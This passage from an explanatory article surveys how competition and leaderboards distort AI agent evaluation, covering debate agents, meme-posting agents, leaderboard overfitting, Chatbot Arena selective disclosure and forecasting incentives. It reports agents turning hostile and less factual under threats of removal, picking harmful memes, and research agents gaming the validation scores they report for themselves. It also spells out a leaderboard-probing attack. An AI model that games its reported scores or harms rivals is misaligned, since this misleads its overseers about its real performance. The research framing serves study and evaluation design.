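| Open research questions | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.89 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.92 |

The competitive prompt also made the answers less reliable. With four agents, the factuality score for persuasive essays fell from 0.50 to 0.26. Accuracy on questions with one correct answer fell from 24% to 20%.

All three behaviour scores were lower with ten agents than with four, which is consistent with the idea that harming one rival helps an agent less when it has more rivals. But the larger groups included six additional models, which may have been less prone to these behaviours regardless of group size.

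A judge that commented fairly on each round's answers reduced the four-agent score for persuasive essays from 1.18 to 0.71. But accuracy on the questions with one correct answer dropped further, to 10%.

The prompt introduced a contest and a threat of removal together, so we can't separate their effects in the debates. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested the threat without rivals. Its agents choose an internet meme about a news event, pick a community to post it in, and earn karma, a score based on upvotes. Some memes are harmful, for example because they contain slurs or fabricated claims about a public figure. Moderators remove 30% of harmful posts, which lowers the agent's karma, and the instructions disclose this risk.

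Three models made the same 33 choices under different instructions. The rate of harmful picks was 2.0 percentage points lower when the instructions told them to pursue karma aggressively and 3.0 points lower when the instructions used threatening language, but neither difference is distinguishable from zero. A rule that would eliminate agents for poor results raised the rate from 29.6% to 38.8%, even when it was stated calmly. The 95% interval for this increase is 1.0 to 17.3 points, so its size is very uncertain.

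A threat of removal can therefore increase harmful behaviour in an agent with no rivals. It may also explain some of the hostility in the debates.

### A tournament that the less harmful agents won

Sakib and colleagues also ran a tournament in which ten models played at once and saw a live leaderboard. The three agents with the fewest harmful picks took the top three places.

| Place | Model | Final karma | Harmful picks |
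|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-235B | 74,309 | 21.7% |
| 2 | GPT-5.1 | 71,752 | 21.7% |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68,781 | 23.3% |
| 4 | Mistral Large | 54,465 | 50.0% |
| 9 | Gemma3-12B | 39,939 | 87.5% |
| 10 | Gemma3-27B | 32,465 | 91.7% |

The result suggests that competition doesn't always reward harm, but this finding depends on the payoffs the designers chose. With a 30% removal rate, the best harmful meme was worth on average about half as much karma as the best harmless one, and it was the worse choice in all 98 events. Harmful memes would become competitive at a removal rate below about 9%, so a platform with lax moderation could produce a very different ranking. The two Gemma models also tended to misunderstand the news events when they played alone, which may have contributed to their low rankings.

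The agents still chose harmful memes often, although the instructions never suggested that these earned more. Nine of the ten agents would have earned more if each of their harmful picks had earned as much as their own popular harmless memes did on average.

Rivals seem to have had little effect on how often the agents chose harmful memes. The ten models averaged 46.3% harmful picks in the tournament, compared with 42.9% when playing alone under ordinary instructions and 57.8% when playing alone under the threat of elimination. Four of them made fewer harmful picks in the tournament than alone under ordinary instructions. Position didn't matter much either. Agents above the median made 37.2% harmful picks, and those below it made 37.8%.

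This isn't a controlled comparison, because the tournament had some different rules and the published results cover only one tournament. The memes also harmed the people they mocked, not rival agents. Agents could reduce a rival's karma by posting in the same community, but their own karma fell by the same 30%, and they had to choose without seeing the rival's move.

### Selection can do harm without a motive

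Competition can also produce bad behaviour in agents that don't know they are competing. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up markets of twenty agents that answered arithmetic questions. The agents were all Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts (their standing instructions). When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with an altered copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned the payment rules or their own results.

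In one market, agents had to pay for every token they wrote but were not fined for wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 37% to 10% over 25 rounds. Prompts that led to shorter answers survived, and agents that wrote less also made more mistakes. In a market that fined wrong answers and charged nothing for tokens, accuracy rose to 94%.

Pilgrim and colleagues included a control without payments, in which the program randomly chose which agents to replace and which prompts to copy. Accuracy in the control ended at 67%, so selection caused the collapse in the first market, not the way the program altered the prompts. Every agent still submitted an answer in every round. By the end, a customer in the first market would have received a wrong answer 90% of the time, even though the agents had no reason to mislead anyone.

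## Why does the top of a leaderboard overstate skill?

The top of a leaderboard overstates skill because the agent that comes first is usually lucky as well as good. Developers can inflate its score further by testing repeatedly on the same data, or by entering many versions and publishing only the best one. When agents play against each other, a high rank also depends on which opponents an agent happened to meet.

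### The luckiest of many

Suppose 20 delivery agents are equally skilled, and private noise with a standard deviation of 5 parcels moves each agent's score. One of them still has to come first. If the noise follows a bell curve, the highest of 20 draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the leader stands about 9.3 parcels above its true level. The effect grows with the size of the field:

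| Equally skilled agents | Leader's average excess (parcels) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 |

Each agent's score is a fair estimate of its skill, but picking the highest score favors agents that got lucky. If all 20 agents ran again on a new day, the old leader would on average do no better than the rest. This effect can be large in practice. In Wang's benchmark of trading agents, one model's six runs would have ranked anywhere from first to fifth out of six.

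### Shrinking a score towards the average

Agents usually do differ in skill, so a high score is partly deserved. Suppose the agents' skills have a standard deviation of 2 parcels, which is a variance of 4. The noise has a variance of 25, so skill accounts for 4/29 of the variance in scores, or about 14%. If skill and noise both follow bell curves, the best estimate of an agent's skill is

*average score + (skill variance / (skill variance + noise variance)) × (agent's score − average score)*

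An agent that scores 10 parcels above average is therefore probably only about 10 × 4/29 = 1.4 parcels better than average. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. In this example, the top scorer among 20 agents would also finish about 10 parcels above average. The most skilled of the 20 would be about 3.7 parcels better than average, so the top scorer usually isn't the most skilled agent.

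More runs reduce this overstatement. If each agent's score is an average over 25 independent runs, the noise variance falls from 25 to 1 and the weight rises from 14% to 80%. The leader would then score about 4.2 parcels above the average, and about 3.3 of those parcels would reflect skill.

When every agent's score is equally noisy, shrinkage brings the scores closer together but doesn't change their order. It can change the order when some agents have had more runs than others. An agent that scores 10 parcels above the average in a single run has an estimated lead of 1.4 parcels, while one that averages 5 parcels above it over 25 runs has an estimated lead of 4.

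So far, a higher score has always meant a higher estimate of skill, but this may not hold when some agents are much less reliable than others and nobody knows which. Denrell and Liu (2012) study this case in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. Suppose half the agents are steady, with noise of 2 parcels, and half are erratic, with noise of 10. Skills have a standard deviation of 2 in both groups.

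| Score above average | Chance that the agent is steady | Estimated skill above average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 46% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.4 |

A steady agent hardly ever scores 10 above the average, so an agent with that score is almost certainly erratic, and its score is poor evidence of its skill. A customer would do better to choose an agent that scored 5 above the average. Prizes for first place make this worse if they encourage agents to gamble, because those that do then fill the top places.

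Denrell, Liu and Le Mens show in *When More Selection is Worse* that repeated selection can raise the average skill of the survivors at first and then lower it, even if skilled and unskilled agents take the same risks.

### How feedback leaks the answers

A second problem arises when developers can see their scores and try again. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, gives contestants test examples without the correct answers, and contestants submit predictions for all of them. The public leaderboard shows their scores on one part of the test set, and their scores on the rest, the private part, decide the final ranking.

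Every public score reveals something about the hidden answers. If a contestant changes one yes-or-no prediction and the score goes up, the new prediction is right. With 4,000 answers behind the public leaderboard, one answer changes the score by 0.00025. Kaggle rounded scores to the nearest 0.00001 in 2015, so contestants could see a change of that size.

Learning one answer per submission is slow. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a faster attack:

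1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that get at least half the answers right.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Each kept list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. With 500 random lists and 4,000 hidden answers, the best single list would score about 52.4% through luck alone, and the majority vote would score about 58%. On new questions the vote would get only 50%, because nothing in the attack involves learning the task.

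The false gain grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden answers. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the leaderboard scored submissions on 4,000 of the 12,000 answers. The attack strongly inflated the score on those 4,000, but its answers to the other 8,000 questions were still random.

### The Ladder algorithm

Kaggle tried to limit this problem mainly by restricting how often contestants could submit. Blum and Hardt instead restrict what the leaderboard reveals. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works like this for a team that wants to lower its error rate:

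1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as 1 percentage point.
2. When the team submits, the program computes its error rate on the hidden answers.
3. If this is lower than the team's best published rate by more than one step, the program rounds it to the nearest step and publishes it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, the program shows the old best rate again.

Suppose a team's best published error rate is 20%. A submission at 19.4% leaves the leaderboard at 20%, and one at 18.7% changes it to 19%. If the next submission is at 18.2%, the leaderboard stays at 19%, because the team now has to get below 18% to change it.

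The team can't combine many small, lucky gains because it never sees them. With steps of 1 point, it can improve its published score only about 100 times, however often it submits. Blum and Hardt use this limit to count the sequences of feedback a team could receive. There are few enough that, with a large test set, probably none leads to a submission with a badly misleading score.

The Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), whereas an attacker can cause an error on the order of √(k/n) on an ordinary leaderboard. If the number of submissions, k, rises from 100 to 10,000, the possible error of an ordinary leaderboard grows tenfold, while the Ladder's bound grows by about a quarter. No leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), because selecting the luckiest of k submissions causes an error of that size even if nobody responds to feedback.

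A fixed step is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates one for each submission. It compares the new submission with the previous best on every test example and requires an improvement of at least

*standard deviation of the differences / √n*

This works like the paired rollouts described earlier. Competing models often fail on the same examples, so the difference between their scores is much less noisy than either score. Blum and Hardt note that this version is a rule of thumb, since the usual theory of significance testing doesn't apply when earlier feedback has influenced the submission.

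Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest through their Ladder algorithm. The rankings nearly matched Kaggle's, with only a few swaps in the top ten. But Kaggle's ranking wasn't very precise. When Blum and Hardt tested the public top ten on the private data, only the entries in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the leader.

The Ladder is weaker against a contestant with several accounts, because each account gets its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts and with the inverse cube of the permitted error, so halving the error requires eight times as much data. The paper nevertheless concludes that something like the Ladder is inevitable.

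### Little overfitting in most Kaggle contests

Overfitting to a test set means improving the score on its examples without improving as much on new ones. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) looked for it in 120 Kaggle contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. The paper compared public scores, which contestants could respond to, with private scores, which they saw only at the end.

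Public and private scores matched closely in nearly all contests. Of the 34 contests that ranked entries by accuracy, only one showed a large mismatch across all its submissions, and its organisers had not split the public and private examples at random. Two more showed a large mismatch among the top 10% of submissions. One of these had a public test set of just 90 examples, and the other had data from only seven people.

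The best entries elsewhere showed some signs of overfitting, but the effect was typically less than 1 percentage point of accuracy. The gaps between public and private scores were often larger than chance alone would produce, but in a test set of 200,000 examples, even a very small gap can be statistically significant.

These results are consistent with Blum and Hardt, whose attack shows what a determined cheat could do. Ordinary contestants build models from the training data, and a change that helps on the public examples usually helps on the private ones too. Blum and Hardt point out that if contestants use the leaderboard only to check whether a new model is clearly better than their last one, they are in effect running the Ladder themselves.

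A large test set also leaves much less luck to exploit. For a model that gets half the answers right, luck in the choice of examples typically moves the accuracy by about 5 points with 90 examples and by 0.1 points with 250,000. Among the contests scored by accuracy, the one that drew the most submissions had roughly 250,000 public examples.

A small amount of overfitting can still decide which entry comes first. Inflating a score by half a point hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether a model is about 80% accurate, but it can reorder ten entries whose scores are all within half a point of each other.

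### AI agents that tune their own models

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes the basic loop that AI research agents now run automatically. The agent edits a training script, trains a model, checks it on a validation set (examples kept aside for comparing models), and decides what to try next. It finally reports the model with the best validation score. That score can overstate the model's skill, both because the agent chose the highest of many scores and because it used earlier scores to design later models.

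*AIRA_2* (2026) discusses the resulting gap on MLE-bench, a benchmark that has agents enter past Kaggle contests and counts how often they would have won a medal. It cites an experiment by Toledo and colleagues (2025) in which choosing the agents' final entries by test score instead of validation score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points.

The agents had therefore often built a solution with a better test score than the one they submitted. But the experiment exaggerates how much they could gain by choosing better. Picking the solution with the highest test score also favors solutions that got lucky on the test, and the medals depend on that same test. If an agent had built 20 equally good solutions, choosing among them by test score would still have raised its medal rate.

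*AIRA_2* gives two causes for the gap. Agents can game the scores they report for themselves, and they use the same validation set to guide the search and to pick the final entry. Random failures when the agents run their code add more noise to the search. Picking the final entry on a separate set of examples would help with the second cause, but would leave less data for everything else.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* examines compression as a possible explanation for why ordinary research keeps the gap small. The proof of the Ladder suggests why short descriptions might help. Suppose an agent's final model must be one of 2^100 possibilities fixed in advance, so that 100 bits are enough to describe it. With 100,000 validation examples, there is a 95% chance that every model on the list has a validation accuracy within about 1.9 points of its true accuracy. This holds however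 many times the agent checks its score. If describing the model takes 10,000 bits, the guarantee weakens to about 19 points, which is too loose to be useful.

### Entering many versions and publishing the best

Developers can also exploit luck without feedback between attempts if they can enter several versions and hide the poor results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) documents this practice on Chatbot Arena, where users put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. The site let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

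Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, and luck in the voting moves each version's rating by about 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. With three versions, the excess would be about 8.5 points. New votes after the release would gradually remove this excess, but they wouldn't remove an advantage that came from choosing the version best suited to the site's voters.

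Private testing has legitimate uses. Singh and colleagues accept that it lets users try anonymous models that are still in development. They object to selective disclosure, and recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. If readers could see all 27 scores, they could account for the selection.

The companies also received very different amounts of data. Singh and colleagues combined records of 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) together received 29.7%. In December 2024 the organisers had published a policy promising consistent sampling of models.

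This data can be valuable for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test with questions from the same source, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The experiment doesn't show how much the model improved at anything else, or that any particular company trained its models this way.

Removing models can distort a leaderboard too. Chatbot Arena's rating method, the Bradley–Terry model, uses shared opponents to compare models that haven't been matched directly, so each removal weakens some of those comparisons. Singh and colleagues found that the site had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. Of the 205, 64% were open-weight or fully open-source.

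Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say the study began after one of those models appeared less often than its commercial rivals. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to check their interpretation, but others can verify the number of private versions and the shares of data against the record.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

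Even with unlimited games and no hidden entries, a single ranking can't always describe how agents perform against one another. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 80% of the time. If every pair plays equally often, each agent wins half its games. Elo would then give all three the same rating and wrongly predict an even match for every pair.

The order then depends on who else enters. The table shows each agent's win rate if every agent plays every other agent equally often, and copies of the same agent win half their games against each other.

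| Agents in the pool | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A, one B, one C | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One A, three Bs, one C | 65% | 50% | 35% |
| One A, one B, three Cs | 35% | 65% | 50% |

A comes first in the second pool and last in the third, though it plays the same way in both. A developer could therefore help one of its agents by entering several others that lose to it.

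*Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) uses α-Rank, a method that can handle such cycles. α-Rank models a population of agents that keeps switching to whichever agent does better against the current ones. The more time the population spends on an agent in the long run, the higher that agent ranks. In the cycle above, the population would spend a third of its time on each of A, B and C, and a reader could see from the underlying results that they form a cycle.

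### How many games a ranking needs

Noisy results make any of these rankings uncertain. An agent that wins 55% of its games against a particular opponent needs about 400 games before its win rate is two standard errors above 50%, and one that wins 52% needs about 2,500.

Ranking a whole group takes more, because every comparison has to be right at the same time. Rowland and colleagues prove that α-Rank gets all of them right with probability at least 1 − δ if each pairing plays more than

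*8 × M² × ln(2SK/δ) / Δ²*

games. Here M is the largest possible payoff, S is the number of possible match-ups, K is the number of players in a game, and Δ is the smallest gap between two agents' average payoffs against the same opponent. For ten agents in a two-player game, with a payoff of 1 for a win, a smallest gap of 0.1 and a 90% chance of success, this gives about 6,600 games per pairing. Halving the gap quadruples the number.

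The formula allows for the worst case, but in experiments with simulated football and a small poker game, about 1,000 games per pairing were enough for reasonably accurate rankings. Rowland and colleagues also reduced the number of games needed by stopping play between agents whose order was already clear and using the remaining games for close comparisons. It still takes a very large number of games to separate nearly equal agents, and no number is enough if they are exactly equal.

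### Agent Island

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) shows how uneven this uncertainty can be within a single leaderboard. Seven language models play a game based on the television show *Survivor*. In each of five rounds, they talk in private, make their case to the group and vote one player out. The eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two. Only the winner gets credit, and Murphy notes that this slows the measurement of skill, since a game gives no information about who came second.

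After 999 games among 49 models, GPT-5.5 was clearly ahead. It had won 68 of its 152 games (45%), whereas an average player in an equal field would win one in seven. Its estimated strength was 5.64 (95% interval 3.73 to 7.97), and there was a 99.8% chance that it was stronger than second-placed GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's estimate was 3.10 and third-placed GPT-5.3-codex's was 2.86. The chance that GPT-5.2 was the stronger of those two was only about 66%, although each had played roughly 250 games.

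Murphy's ratings include a form of shrinkage, because each model's estimated strength starts at 1 and moves from there as results come in. One model won two of its five games (40%), a better record than GPT-5.2's 31%, but its estimated strength was only 1.82, with an interval from 0.37 to 4.67.

The opponents also affected the results because voters tended to favor finalists from their own company. When the two finalists came from different companies, voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely than other voters to support their own company's finalist, with a 95% interval from 4.7 to 11.8. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI's models and 3.7 points for Anthropic's, the latter not distinguishable from zero. A field with many OpenAI models may therefore help an OpenAI finalist. Murphy points out that this conflicts with the rating method, which assumes that a model's strength doesn't depend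 on who else is playing.

### MindGames and opponents who make mistakes

In some contests an agent can do well because its opponents break the rules. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 conference with 944 agents from 76 teams. The organisers let teams improve their agents on an open ladder, then froze the entries and reset the ratings for a final stage. The reset removed any luck in the earlier ratings, but the agents still differed greatly in how often they made illegal moves.

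| Game | What happens after an illegal move | Final-stage games with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma | The program plays "cooperate" instead | 0% |
| Colonel Blotto (dividing troops between battlefields) | One retry, then the agent loses | 8.5% |
| Codenames (giving one-word clues to a partner) | The game ends at once | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia (finding the hidden killers) | One retry, or the program corrects the move | 50.3% |

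The zero for the Prisoner's Dilemma comes partly from the program's corrections, so it doesn't show that every agent followed the rules.

Secret Mafia had the most serious problem. The winner among the smaller models made an error in only 4 of its 130 games, but its opponents made errors in 129. That is more than the game's overall rate of 50.3% would suggest, so this agent seems to have met unusually error-prone opponents. In 61 of its games, an opponent's forfeit ended play. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal game, so the agents had hardly begun to lie or look for liars, which the game was supposed to test.

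Codenames was a milder case. Opponents' errors ended 34 of the leading agent's 69 games, and its own errors ended four. But in Colonel Blotto, the top three agents made no illegal moves in 446 games, and their opponents' errors ended only six.

Following the rules is a real skill, and it matters to anyone who needs a reliable agent. But an agent that wins because others fail would lose this advantage against more careful opponents. *MINDGAMES* suggests treating a ranking as a measure of robustness to opponents' failures, rather than strategic skill, if more than about 30% of games contain an error and games that end early typically do so before half the normal length.

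The choice of score can also change the ranking. In Secret Mafia, smaller models had higher TrueSkill ratings than models in the unlimited division, but lower total rewards, which were close to zero. TrueSkill, like Elo, adjusts for the strength of opponents. The two divisions had different pools of opponents, so neither measure compares them fairly.

To test later agents, the organisers released a fixed set of opponents with strong ratings and low error rates. A new agent plays 198 games against them in a balanced mix of roles, and only its own rating changes. This keeps weak or careless opponents from inflating the result and makes agents tested at different times comparable. But developers can practise against the same few opponents as often as they like, which brings back the problem of the reused test. Some teams in the competition had already trained Colonel Blotto agents that exploited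 particular opponents' habits and played poorly against others.

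## Which reward rules hold up under noise and competition?

No reward rule holds up for every purpose, so a designer must first decide what the comparison is for. To improve an agent's average behaviour, the designer can reward it for its margin over a fixed reference agent. A large prize for first place suits a designer who will use only the best result. To get honest forecasts, the designer must either reward every forecaster for accuracy or draw the winner by lottery. Choosing an agent to deploy depends more on careful measurement than on the prizes.

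### Live peers or a fixed reference agent

A frozen reference agent can show whether a whole pool of peers is improving. It can also replace the peers as the baseline for rewards, so that each agent's reward is its own score minus the reference agent's score on the same noise schedule.

Suppose again that the shared noise has a variance of 100 and the private noise a variance of 25, so an absolute score has a variance of 125. Subtracting the score from one run of the reference agent cuts the variance to 50. Subtracting the average of four runs cuts it to 31.25, the same as subtracting the average of four live peers.

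The bigger difference is how much the agents gain by harming each other. In the storm example, agent A doubled its relative reward by blocking B's loading bay. If A were instead compared with a reference agent in a separate copy of the city, it would gain nothing by blocking B.

| | Live peers | Fixed reference agent in its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared noise | Cancels if the peers meet the same conditions | Cancels if the reference agent runs on the same schedule |
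| Sabotage | Lowering the peers' scores raises the agent's reward | The agent can't reach its yardstick |
| Drift of the pool | Improvement by the peers looks like decline by the agent | The yardstick stays where it was |
| Main weakness | The yardstick depends on who else takes part | The yardstick goes out of date |

A reference agent goes out of date when newer agents respond differently to the same events. Suppose a new agent routes around floods so well that a storm lowers its score by only a third as much as it lowers the reference agent's. The weather contributes about 11 to the variance of the new agent's own score, and subtracting the reference agent's full loss raises that contribution to about 44. The designer can then choose a newer reference agent and run both reference agents on the same schedules to link the two scales.

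In a live market, the reference agent has to trade alongside the other agents, so they may be able to harm it. Agents that compete for the same customers have an incentive to sabotage each other, whatever benchmark they are measured against.

### Prizes when the noise is unknown

Sometimes a designer can rank agents but can't measure their scores precisely, and has to divide a fixed budget among the places. If the designer knew how the noise was distributed, the best schedule would normally give equal prizes to some number of top places and nothing to the rest. Drugov and Ryvkin work out how to divide the budget when the designer doesn't know the distribution.

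The agents in this model are identical and indifferent to risk. Each chooses how much effort to make, at a cost that rises with effort, and its output is its effort plus private noise. The designer chooses the prizes as if an adversary would then choose the noise that makes the agents work least. The adversary's only limit is a cap on the noise's entropy, a measure of how spread out the noise is. Without the cap, the adversary could spread the outputs so far apart that near ties would be rare, and the agents would have almost no incentive to work.

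In a very large contest, the best prize for an agent that beats a fraction z of the field is

*prize = −ln(1 − z)*

with the average prize equal to 1. The median agent gets 0.69, an agent at the 90th percentile gets 2.30, and one at the 99th gets 4.61.

This shape spreads the budget evenly over all the points where extra effort might move an agent up. If the designer put the whole budget into one step, such as a prize for the top tenth, the adversary would make near ties rare at that point. An even spread leaves no single point for the adversary to target. The steps get larger towards the top because fewer agents collect them. Half the field collects a step at the median, but only 1% collects one at the 99th percentile, so the same money funds a step 50 times as large there.

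The pattern holds less closely in small contests. The table shows the best schedule for eight agents, as percentages of the budget, next to a simple rule that Drugov and Ryvkin suggest for large fields. The rule divides the budget into equal parts for first place, the top two, the top three and so on, and shares each part among the agents that qualify.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
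| Best schedule for eight | 51.1 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Simple rule for large fields | 37.0 | 22.8 | 15.6 | 10.9 | 7.3 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 0 |

Every agent except the last gets a prize, and first place gets more than half of the total. Second, third and fourth place get equal prizes because, in such a small field, the scores that decide neighbouring places overlap heavily. The much larger first prize therefore also motivates agents that might otherwise finish third or fourth.

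Winner-takes-all does nearly as well with three agents, losing at most about 7% of the effort if the cost of effort is quadratic. The loss can reach 35.5% with four agents and 98.9% with ten.

Several of these assumptions fail for trained agents. Their skills differ, effort isn't normally a burden to them, and they can often choose how much risk to take, whereas in the model, noise is outside their control. A developer with a simulator can also measure the noise by replaying schedules, which reduces the need to plan for the worst case.

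The training algorithm may also undo the spacing between prizes. If GRPO standardised the eight prizes in the table, first place would have an advantage of +2.35, and second, third and fourth place would each have +0.02. Winner-takes-all gives first place +2.47, so the robust schedule would give the top rollout nearly the same advantage. The model fits the people who build agents better than it fits the agents themselves. A team entering a contest has to decide how many weeks of work to put in without knowing how noisy the judging will be.

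### When only the best result matters

A designer who will use one result and discard the rest, such as the best of ten proofs, can accept many failures. In Nutz and Zhang's model, winner-takes-all is the best scheme for the top result even when gambling lowers the average. The designer must be able to recognise a good result, which is easier with proofs that a checker can verify than with trading returns, where the best of ten may have been luck.

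Steep prizes may have another advantage when contestants can pad their scores. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models a contest in which contestants divide their time between creative work, which draws on their expertise, and mechanical work, such as trying hundreds of settings, which AI makes easy. Both raise the score, but the organiser values only the creative work. In the model, competition leads the less able contestants to do too much mechanical work, and prizes that favour the top more strongly lead all contestants to do more creative work.

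Qiu and colleagues used a language model to identify creative and mechanical work in nearly 1,500 scripts from Kaggle contests held before ChatGPT's release. Stronger contestants used a clearly higher number of creative techniques than weaker ones, and about as many mechanical techniques. This supports distinguishing the two kinds of work, but it doesn't test whether steeper prizes would change the mix. The contestants were also people with private expertise, which copies of one model don't have.

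### Why a prize for the top forecaster rewards exaggeration

Forecasting contests are a clear case of a prize for rank making contestants misreport what they believe. A common measure of accuracy for a yes-or-no event is the quadratic score:

*score = 1 − (reported probability − outcome)²*

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who is paid this score earns most, on average, by reporting its true belief. If it believes an event has an 80% chance, its expected score is 0.840 for reporting 80% and 0.818 for reporting 95%.

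Suppose instead that only the higher of two scores wins a prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and its rival reports 90%. If the first forecaster honestly reports 80%, it wins only if the event doesn't happen, so it expects a 20% chance of winning. Reporting 95% raises that chance to 80%, because it then wins if the event happens.

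Andrew Landgraf won Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict college basketball results. He told Kaggle that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of winning a prize.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that a forecaster that is far better than the rest can gain by understating its confidence, however many events there are. Suppose it knows that each of 11 events has a 90% chance of happening, while its rivals report 50% for all of them. If it reports 90%, it needs at least eight of the events to happen in order to win, which has a probability of 98.1%. If it reports 70%, it needs only seven, which raises its chance of winning to 99.7% but lowers its average score.

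More encouragingly, Monroe and colleagues also find that two forecasters stay roughly honest if both think they might win and neither can predict the other's reports or the events very well.

### A lottery that restores honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest that picks a single winner without randomness cannot always make honesty strictly the best choice. For any set of outcomes, a forecaster either wins or doesn't. The infinitely many possible reports can therefore produce only finitely many patterns of wins and losses, so some false report must do as well as the true one.

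Their solution, called ELF, is a lottery with n forecasters in which

*chance of winning = 1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n*

This lottery turns a relative reward into a probability of winning. The forecaster can't change the others' scores, so its chance of winning is highest when it maximises its own expected score, which it does by reporting what it believes. The table applies the lottery to the forecaster that believes 80% and whose rival reports 90%.

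| Report | Chance of winning if the event happens | Chance of winning if it doesn't | Overall chance, by its own belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 48.5% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| 95% | 50.4% | 45.4% | 49.4% |

Exaggerating now lowers the forecaster's chance of winning instead of quadrupling it.

The lottery is necessary only because there is one prize to award. If the organiser can reward everyone, it can give each forecaster its score as a reward, with or without subtracting the average of the others' scores. A developer training forecasting agents can do this because training rewards cost no money. Converting the scores to ranks before training would again encourage agents to exaggerate their forecasts.

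### What honesty costs in selection

The ELF lottery is poor at finding the best forecaster. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event whose true probability is 50%. Alice reports 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. If the highest score wins, Alice can't win, although her forecast is perfect. Under ELF, her chance of winning is still only about 39%, and Bob and Charlie have about 31% each.

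With n forecasters, ELF never gives any of them more than a 2/n chance of winning, so even a perfect forecaster among eight wins at most a quarter of the time. Witkowski and colleagues show that, for two forecasters and one event, no contest that makes honest reporting the best strategy can do better under mild conditions. With many independent events, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize then slowly approaches 100% as the number of events grows.

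Frongillo and colleagues also propose a quicker lottery, which chooses each forecaster with a probability proportional to

*exp(η × total score)*

A small η makes a forecaster's chance of winning almost linear in the score on any one event, so exaggerating gains little. The table shows how many events, according to the formulas, are enough to guarantee with 95% probability that the winner's average squared error is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's. At this setting, the quicker lottery keeps every sensible report within 1 percentage point of the forecaster's belief.

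| Contest | Events for 8 forecasters | Events for 100 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins, if everyone is honest | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| One lottery per event | 22,000 | 444,000 |
| Quicker lottery | 115,000 | 166,000 |

These figures are upper limits, and a real contest might need far fewer events. The number of events the quicker lottery requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters, but its large constant makes its guarantee worse than the other lottery's with eight forecasters.

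Organisers don't seem to want lotteries anyway. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) know of no significant contest that has used either kind. Their paper, *WOMAC*, keeps the highest-score rule but scores forecasts against an estimate of the true probability instead of the outcome. The estimate is the average forecast of the most accurate peers. Suppose an event with a 5% chance happens, and a forecaster said 6%. Its squared error is 0.88 against the outcome, but only 0.0004 against its best peers' average if that average was 4%.

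Srinivasan and colleagues tested this on two past contests, one with 50 questions and 1,683 forecasters and the other with 58 questions and 304 forecasters. In both, the new scores predicted accuracy on unused questions better than ordinary scores did. Past data can't show whether forecasters would be honest under the new rule. The supporting proof covers only a contest scored against the true probabilities. The method would also punish a forecaster who is right when the best peers are all wrong, which is a serious risk if several agents use the same model and share its mistakes.

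### Choosing one agent from eight

Suppose a company wants to choose one of eight delivery agents and has a simulator of the city. It can run up to 200 episodes per agent, plus 200 for a reference agent. The table lists the steps of a possible design.

| Step | Problem it addresses | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
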